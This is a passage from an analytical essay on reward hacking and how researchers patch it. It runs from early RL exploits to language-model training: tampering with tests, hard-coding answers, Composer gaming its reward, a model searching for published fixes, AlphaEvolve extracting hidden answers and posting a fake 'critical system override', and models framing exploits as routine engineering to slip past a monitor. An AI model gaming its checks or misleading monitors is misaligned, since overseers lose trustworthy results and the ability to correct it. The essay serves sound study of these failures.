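The obvious patches are to fasten the table to the floor, measure the block's position relative to the table, or subtract points when the table moves. Fastening the table would be the simplest and would remove the exploit completely.

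It is unclear whether anyone stopped the table from moving. The version history has four entries, and none mentions the table. Two describe a change of software library, one describes a reset that did not restore the environment properly, and one describes a starting position that did not match the documentation. DeepMind's list gives the environment in Chopra's report as version 0, but the history starts at version 1. Someone may have fixed the table in place between those two versions without recording it in the history, or the table may still move.

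### A cheetah too fast for its simulator

HalfCheetah, another of the MuJoCo robots, is a flat two-legged animal that earns more points the faster it runs forward. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used it to test automatic tuning in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learned to predict the effects of its actions and used those predictions to plan. Human experts had chosen the agent's settings, such as how quickly it learned and how far ahead it planned, but the researchers let a program choose them.

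One tuning method trains many agents together with different settings. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the copied settings. Some of the tuned agents stopped running and did continuous cartwheels. The best reached about 50,000 points in episodes of 1,000 steps. Since the reward is essentially forward speed, that implies an average of about 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour). Agents that ran normally got about 10,000 points, which implies roughly 36 kilometres per hour.

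Some cartwheeling agents moved so fast that the numbers in the simulator overflowed, which broke the simulation and stopped the training run. Feldt's aircraft brakes had also caused an overflow, but the program scored that one as a perfect landing.

Zhang and colleagues disclosed the problem clearly, giving it a separate section, including a video, and marking the affected results on their graphs. They stopped drawing a curve once a third of the agents had crashed. They describe no fix in the main text, and in the introduction they list an agent that broke the simulator among the achievements of automatic tuning.

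Automatic tuning improved the final score about tenfold in HalfCheetah, but only 1.5 to 2 times in Hopper, a one-legged robot that did not have the cartwheel exploit. Much of the tenfold gain must come from cartwheels, because normal running could not earn close to 50,000 points. The runs without cartwheels are therefore better evidence of how much tuning helps a robot to run.

One version of the tuning method prevented the exploit by accident. It returned an agent to an earlier saved state when its score dropped sharply. An agent had to stumble and fall before it could discover cartwheels. Falling lowered its score, so the program kept undoing that first step. In one set of experiments, all the agents tuned this way learned a fast run. Judged by score alone, this version looked worse than the one that produced cartwheels.

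In a later blog post, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the cartwheels as evidence that existing algorithms could do far better than people had thought. They also called for new simulators and tasks, arguing that years of comparing scores on the same few robots had left the field "vulnerable to being gamed". The call for new simulators and tasks is better supported than the claim about algorithms, because a cartwheel at 180 kilometres per hour shows that an algorithm can raise a score but not that it can control a robot.

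It would have been easy to patch the environment to end an episode when the cheetah turned upside down, much as episodes end for some other robots when they fall. But scores under the new rule would not have been comparable with years of published results. The same problem discouraged people from editing Atari games.

The environment had been in use since 2016, so its flaw had probably been there for about five years before this report. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. An environment with no reported exploits may therefore still have one that no agent has been good enough to find.

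### What is usually missing

Reports seldom include failed patches. The table lists four exploits whose first patch clearly failed, and three of those accounts come from the 2018 collection. When a paper describes a single patch that worked, readers usually can't tell whether the team had tried others first.

The record also leaves out discarded training runs. If a team trains 20 agents, sees an exploit in five, deletes those and publishes the average of the other 15, readers will think the method is reliable and the environment has no problems. Ecoffet and colleagues also removed the results of a bug, but they reported how many of their searches had used it, so readers can judge how easily the method found it.

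Only the papers on human feedback give hours of labour. For the other cases, we can't tell whether a repair took an afternoon or several months, so it is hard to compare the effort of patching an exploit with the effort of preventing it.

Reports also often leave out whether training restarted after a patch or continued with the same agent. Suppose a team finds an exploit on the eighth day of a ten-day run, and its paper reports only "ten days of training." The team may have patched the exploit and started again, using 18 days of computing in total. Or it may have continued with the same agent, which could finish sooner but would leave the agent with habits it learned from the exploit, and perhaps with stored experiences in which the exploit earned high reward.

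An agent's performance can depend heavily on what it keeps from earlier training. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a weak HalfCheetah agent with a copy of a strong one, they normally copied the strong agent's recorded experience too. When they left that experience out, scores fell by 25% in one set of experiments and 75% in another. They were not testing a patch, but the result shows why "we fixed the bug and trained again" is an incomplete description if it leaves out what the agent kept from earlier training.

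### Why the cases do not give a rate

These collections alone can't be used to estimate how common exploits were, because they include only published ones. The number of published exploits depends on how often exploits occurred, but also on how many experiments people ran, how often someone noticed an exploit, and how often that person wrote about it.

Suppose researchers ran 1,000 experiments and published five exploits. Exploits could have occurred in 100 of the experiments, with one in 20 noticed and reported, or in only ten, with half noticed and reported. The published record would look the same in both cases.

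Changes over time are also hard to interpret. DeepMind's list dates 25 of its 62 examples to 2018 or 2019, its first two years, and only one, the cartwheeling cheetah, to a later year. The early count is higher because people were submitting examples more actively then, not because exploits became rare in 2020. Some of the examples dated 2018 also describe much older experiments that Lehman and colleagues had just published.

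Comparisons between fields have the same problem. Many of the best-known cases come from evolutionary search, but the 2018 call for anecdotes went only to people who worked on digital evolution. A similar call to robotics laboratories might have produced just as many. Companies that train language models also disclose exploits selectively, so counting cases in each period would not show whether exploits have become more common.

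The collections do show that exploits occurred in many kinds of environment, over several decades and with very different algorithms, and that experienced researchers often failed to foresee them. To estimate how often exploits occur, someone would have to choose a set of experiments without knowing which ones contained exploits, and then inspect the behaviour in every run. The archive that Cheney's team left would still allow this, at least for the soft robots.

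## Whether these cases foreshadow human intervention in language-model training

Language models first learn to predict text. Many developers then train them by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as fixing a bug in a program. In that task, the model is the agent, and its environment consists of a copy of the program's files, tools to edit them, and tests to run on the result. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt that passes the tests earns a reward of 1. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average.

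Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard task. Fifteen fail, and one passes by tampering with the tests. The average reward is 1/16, so the tampering attempt is 0.94 above average and the algorithm reinforces it strongly. On an easier task where eight honest attempts also pass, the average is 9/16, and the tampering attempt is only 0.44 above it. Models therefore tend to learn exploits first on tasks they can't yet do. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that early exploits appeared 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

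*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually build such tasks from public software projects. They take a bug report, restore the files to their state before the repair, and hide tests that the old version fails and the repaired version passes. Known exploits include deleting or changing tests, hard-coding answers for the test inputs, and ending the program early with a success code.

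### GenProg and its modern counterparts

The same problem arose in GenProg, a system that used evolutionary search to repair software. People gave GenProg a faulty program and a set of tests, and it evolved altered versions of the program. A version's fitness was the number of tests it passed.

Lehman and colleagues describe three exploits. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In other experiments, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One version deleted the files, and the test software then gave perfect scores to that version and all its peers. In another project, testers limited programs' processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor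 time.

The deleted files were discovered because many programs suddenly got perfect scores, and people who inspected those programs found that they were still broken. In all three cases the testers changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviour, and GenProg "eventually" produced working repairs. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many rounds that took.

Language models have found exploits much like these. Lu and colleagues gave a model a number puzzle with two public examples, 3 and 7, which both have the answer 1. The model wrote a program that returned 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two. This is wrong for 15, where the answer is 5, but the tests covered only the two examples, so the program passed every check, as the empty list had.

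Composer, a coding model made by the software company Cursor, behaved similarly to the sleeping programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training it on real users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written.

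Composer also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The training software discarded examples with broken commands, so Composer was not penalized for them. Cursor's team patched this by counting those examples as failures, and changed the reward for edits to stop the decline in editing.

### Tightening AlphaEvolve's checks

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary system from Google DeepMind in which a language model writes the mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying it to 67 mathematical problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the software that scored its answers.

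Some loopholes arose because a check tested a condition at only some points. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, and the software checks it at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on. The function (*x* − 0.3)(*x* − 0.4) passes, although it is negative between 0.3 and 0.4. Checking more points makes the gaps smaller but doesn't remove them. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast check that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. In another, they looked for the largest sofa that fits round a corner. They moved the sofa in very small steps and counted only the parts they could prove had stayed inside the corridor.

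They also set AlphaEvolve a guessing game in which it had to write a program that identified a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a second, cheaper language model that knew the answer. This second model was told never to reveal the function, but some wordings got it to give the formula away. For example, when asked whether the function was periodic, it might start by saying that this was easy to decide for 1/(x+6). The best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract the answer.

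Georgiev and colleagues restricted the cheap model to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This worked better, but the model often gave wrong answers, so the patched game was noisy.

Georgiev and colleagues left another exploit alone. In a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve had to find a $110 prize by questioning guards, some of whom lied. It soon found a perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. AlphaEvolve eventually wrote a message announcing a "critical system override" that required the guard to tell the truth, and the average rose to $110. The researchers present this as an interesting finding, much as OpenAI's researchers had presented box surfing.

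### Noticing exploits among thousands of tasks

Sims could look at the best creatures after each run, but one person could not realistically check every attempt in a large language-model training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training on 1,568 tasks at each step, with 16 attempts at each task, or about 25,000 attempts per step. At one minute per attempt, checking the 30 steps that Xiaomi charts would take one person about 12,500 hours, or six years of full-time work. One minute would also be far too little, because a typical attempt contains more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

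Cheney's team was already running huge numbers of attempts before language models, with about a million simulations for each condition. Those robots all shared one simulator, so one repair covered them all. But each coding task used to train a language model can have its own tests, files and leaks, so a repair to one may not cover the others.

In Xiaomi's early experiments, the model often looked up published solutions. When asked to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing software, it installed a newer version and read the corrected code. Xiaomi removed later versions from each project's history, deleted files that might contain the answer, and cut off access to outside sources of the fix. It then used a separate program, driven by a language model, to search the tasks for remaining exploits.

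This program found many routes that Xiaomi had not seen during training. Xiaomi closed them and repeated the search, which kept finding more in later rounds. This exploit-and-patch cycle took place before the main training run and ended when the search could no longer find a successful exploit in any task.

Audits continued during training, and attempts with confirmed exploits received no reward. These made up less than 2% of attempts, which could still mean up to about 500 per step, and the figure excludes any exploits the audits missed.

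People still notice some exploits because the output looks odd. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users and staff noticed ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Its use of the word had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that two thirds of the mentions came from a "Nerdy" personality setting that accounted for only 2.5% of responses. On average, Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

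The flaw was harmless, but OpenAI's staff took months to trace it. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without goblins or gremlins. They found that a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored outputs with the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are more likely to be caught when real users supply the feedback, so that each one becomes a kind of bug report. Sims made a similar point in 1994 about using evolution to debug a simulator. The argument holds for exploits that users can see, such as a missing edit, but users may accept a plausible repair that fails in a rare case. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 successful attempts that had served as training data for another coding model. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved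 differently from the correct repair on a case described in the bug report.

### Patches written by a model

Lu and colleagues at Tencent had a language model repair the tasks while another model was training on them. They built 256 coding tasks with eight kinds of weakness, such as tests the model in training could edit. That model had 4 billion parameters and made 256 attempts in each of 160 steps. Its earlier training had included 3,000 examples of exploits, so it didn't have to discover the idea of exploiting tasks from scratch.

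Without any intervention, exploits made up 36.9% of all attempts, and about two thirds of those in the last ten steps. In the main experiment, detection programs checked every passing attempt for signs such as an altered test file. When they found one, a larger model with 32 billion parameters examined the exploit and proposed a change to the task. The change took effect only if it passed three automatic checks:

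- The task description and the scored tests had to remain intact.
- The exploit had to fail.
- Known good solutions had to pass.

Exploits fell to 0.06% of attempts, or about 25 of 40,960. The larger model had to write only 11 patches itself, because the software copied repairs to similar tasks 341 times.

The last two checks also protect against false alarms. If the detection programs flag a correct solution by mistake, a patch that makes that solution fail should also make the known good solutions fail. In two of the training runs, the checks rejected all 448 repairs that started from false alarms.

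Lu and colleagues compared repairing the tasks with penalising exploits in unrepaired tasks. Penalties based on the same detection programs kept exploits to 0.14% of attempts, but they also punished many correct solutions that ran too slowly. The model trained with penalties solved 38.3% of 120 new tasks in at least one of eight tries, compared with 46.7% for the model trained on repaired tasks.

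When a language model decided on the penalties by reading the trained model's output, including its reasoning, the exploit rate rose slightly, to 39.6%. The trained model had learned to describe its exploits as routine engineering. Bowen Baker, who had led the hide-and-seek project, reported a similar effect with colleagues in 2025.

Removing suspicious tasks also failed, because one false alarm in 16 attempts was enough to remove a task. If each correct solution has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten correct solutions has a 40% chance of removal every time it comes up. By step 55, only five of the 256 tasks were left.

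These results fit the pattern in the evolved-creature cases, where patches tended to hold if they removed the source of the undeserved score. They are better evidence than the old anecdotes because the training runs started from the same model and had the same computing budget. But each condition apparently had only one run, and Lu's team chose both the weaknesses and the signs the detection programs looked for. Still, the programs also caught all 731 exploits of two kinds that had not appeared in training.

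Model-written repairs are much less reliable when nobody reruns the exploit. *Auditing Reward Hackability* used a language model to judge whether newly generated tests would block known exploits. The researchers could check 61 of its positive judgments by running the code, and 30 of those were wrong. The model classified seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

Even rerunning the exploit shows only that it no longer works. Krcah's second jumping score would probably have passed Lu's last two checks, because motionless towers scored nothing, creatures that actually jumped still scored, and the somersault had not yet appeared.

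### When the habit outlasts the patch

In many of the early cases, researchers could discard an agent and cheaply train another. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. A developer who has spent that much has a strong reason to patch the tasks and continue training the same model.

Lu and colleagues took a model that had already learned to exploit its tasks and repaired those tasks. Exploits in training fell from 88.3% of attempts to zero within two steps. But after 80 steps of training on repaired tasks, the model still used exploits in 85.7% of its attempts at new, unrepaired tasks. A model trained with repairs from the start used none. The training data alone would have made the late repairs look completely successful.

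OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with the goblins. It had rewarded the Nerdy style only under the Nerdy setting, but goblins became more common outside that setting too. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because some of the model's outputs became training examples for later models. It retired the setting, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI therefore added a line to GPT-5.5's standing instructions for Codex telling it to avoid mentioning goblins.

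Habits learned from more serious exploits can spread as well. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained two models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without being asked, one model used exploits in about a quarter of cases and the other in less than 5%. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that deceptive habits learned by exploiting training tasks carry over to other tasks.

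Teaching a model good values first may not stop it from exploiting flawed rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave models "character training", meant to instil rules or values, and then trained them on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. The character training did not prevent exploits on new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating.

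Developers can also withdraw a model while they work on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use, it took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that could interrupt its work. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations and restored limited access.

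OpenAI doesn't say that a faulty training task had rewarded these actions, so they may not have been exploits in the sense used for the earlier cases. The response still resembles Ofria's, because people learned from a failure that their test had missed something and changed the test. It carries a similar risk, since a model can learn to do well on the new tests without behaving better elsewhere. OpenAI reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures.

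### What companies disclose

Some current reports are more informative than the old ones. Lu and colleagues give results for the methods that failed, which researchers in the early cases rarely did. Xiaomi explains how it cleaned its tasks, shows how the share of exploitable tasks changed from round to round, and has released some of its environments. But neither team says how many hours people spent on the repairs.

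Jackson and colleagues describe two exploits in Composer but do not say how many others they found or how often either occurred. OpenAI's account of the paused model gives examples but no count of incidents. These omissions are choices about what to publish, and a company has commercial reasons to publish little. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments. A detailed list of faults and repairs would be useful to competitors building their own environments.

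As a result, outsiders sometimes have only hearsay. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who had heard from people in the data industry that a pause in Anthropic's reinforcement learning had spread to its purchases of training data. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show which tasks were faulty or what anyone changed.

Academic researchers also left patches out of their papers, and company secrecy adds to this problem. The academics could often talk about their patches later, but company employees may not be free to.

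### How far the likeness goes

One argument for continuity is that the flaws are similar. GenProg deleted the files that held the answers, and language models tamper with tests. Another is that people patch the same parts of the setup. Cursor changed a reward, Xiaomi changed its environments, and OpenAI changed its tests and training data. The US standards agency NIST also connects the two periods, introducing cheating by language models by saying that researchers "have long known" that AI systems exploit loopholes.

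Some researchers have worked on both the earlier systems and language models. Besides Baker, they include Jan Leike, who helped develop learning from human preferences, and Jonathan Uesato, who co-wrote the 2020 essay on specification gaming. Leike and Uesato also co-wrote the 2025 Anthropic study.

A sceptic could reply that this likeness is too general to mean much, since any programmer finds bugs, fixes them and tests again. The early cases would be more significant if they had foreshadowed a specific later result. One candidate is the Pong experiment, in which agents found exploits when all the human feedback came at the start of training. When Lu and colleagues repaired their tasks only before training, the repair model found and fixed faults in just nine of the 256 tasks, and exploits were as common as with no repairs.

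That prediction holds only in part. When the software also copied those early repairs to 192 similar tasks, exploits fell to 0.05% of attempts. Repairs during training still led to better results on new tasks, where the model solved 46.7% instead of 41.7%. So early patching can prevent many exploits if the same few flaws occur in many tasks.

Language models also differ from the earlier systems because they can recognise tests and reason about how to pass them, which probably helps them find exploits faster. GenProg deleted its answer files through blind variation, while Xiaomi's model wrote "Let me look for the fix" before searching for a newer version of the software. But an exploit earns the same reward whether the system finds it by accident or by deliberate search, so the repair is often the same. Written reasoning can make diagnosis easier, as long as training doesn't encourage the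 model to disguise it.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* argues that exploits depend on how training unfolds as well as on badly specified rewards. This was also true of the early cases. The hide-and-seek agents learned box surfing only after enough training, and the simulated cheetah's cartwheels appeared when a program tuned the learning settings.

A more important difference is that exploits learned by a language model can spread to other tasks. This could not happen with an agent trained only to play Pong. OpenAI warned in its 2016 post on the racing boat that an agent trained on many games might carry a bad lesson into a new one, but none of the early cases showed how persistent such a lesson could be. They therefore give little idea of how much harm can remain after a late patch.

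In 2017, a model called the Blocker was already stopping forbidden actions in Atari games by applying a rule that people had taught it. Models can now also write the repair themselves.

The early cases were therefore a good guide to how exploits arise and why a first patch may fail, but not to what happens when the same model goes on to do thousands of other tasks.

### Who improved the system?

Xiaomi's report has "Towards Self-Improvement" in its title, and Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can "autonomously discover" mathematical constructions. Both reports also describe substantial human work. Xiaomi's staff cleaned the tasks over several rounds. Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it. They add that combining human expertise with computing power generally gave the best results.

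AlphaEvolve did find the constructions without being told what they were, so the claims aren't false. But "autonomously" describes only the search, which ran within a problem that people had set up and, in some cases, had repaired after the search exploited it. The same qualification applies to hide-and-seek.

Lu and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much patching can matter. Before reinforcement learning, their model solved 24.2% of the new tasks in at least one of eight tries. After 160 training steps without any intervention, it solved 21.7%. With repairs it reached 46.7%, so the gain in that experiment depended entirely on somebody or something dealing with the exploits.

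The repair process was automated, but the system was not improving itself. A separate model, eight times the size of the one in training, wrote the repairs and did not learn anything in the process. People had written the detection programs, the three checks and the list of permitted kinds of repair. Lu and colleagues add that tasks with unclear descriptions may still need human review.

The division of labour varies widely between cases.

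| Case | Who or what noticed the exploit | Who or what wrote the patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | People inspecting suspiciously perfect programs | People | Working repairs, eventually |
| AlphaEvolve's guessing game | The researchers | The researchers | Better, but with many wrong answers |
| Composer's missing edits | Cursor's team, through monitoring | Cursor's team | Editing rate stabilised |
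| ChatGPT's goblins | Users and OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's staff, after Codex helped find the cause | Habit persisted in the next model |
| MiMo-V2.6's leaked solutions | Xiaomi's staff, then a model searching for leaks | Xiaomi's staff | Confirmed exploits below 2% |
| Lu and colleagues' coding tasks | Detection programs written by people | A larger model | Exploits at 0.06% |

Models now help at every step, but the last case is the only one in which a model wrote the patches and put them into use without a person approving each one. None of these companies reports what share of its patches models write, and six cases that happened to be published aren't enough to estimate it. It could be much higher at companies that say little about their training.

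A claim that a system improved by itself would be easier to judge if the developers reported how often anyone changed the tasks, rewards or tests during the work, and who or what made each change. They could also train a second copy from the same starting point on the unpatched tasks, as Lu and colleagues did. At $2.6 million a run, few developers of large models are likely to do this at full scale, but training a smaller model could show whether the patches made much difference.
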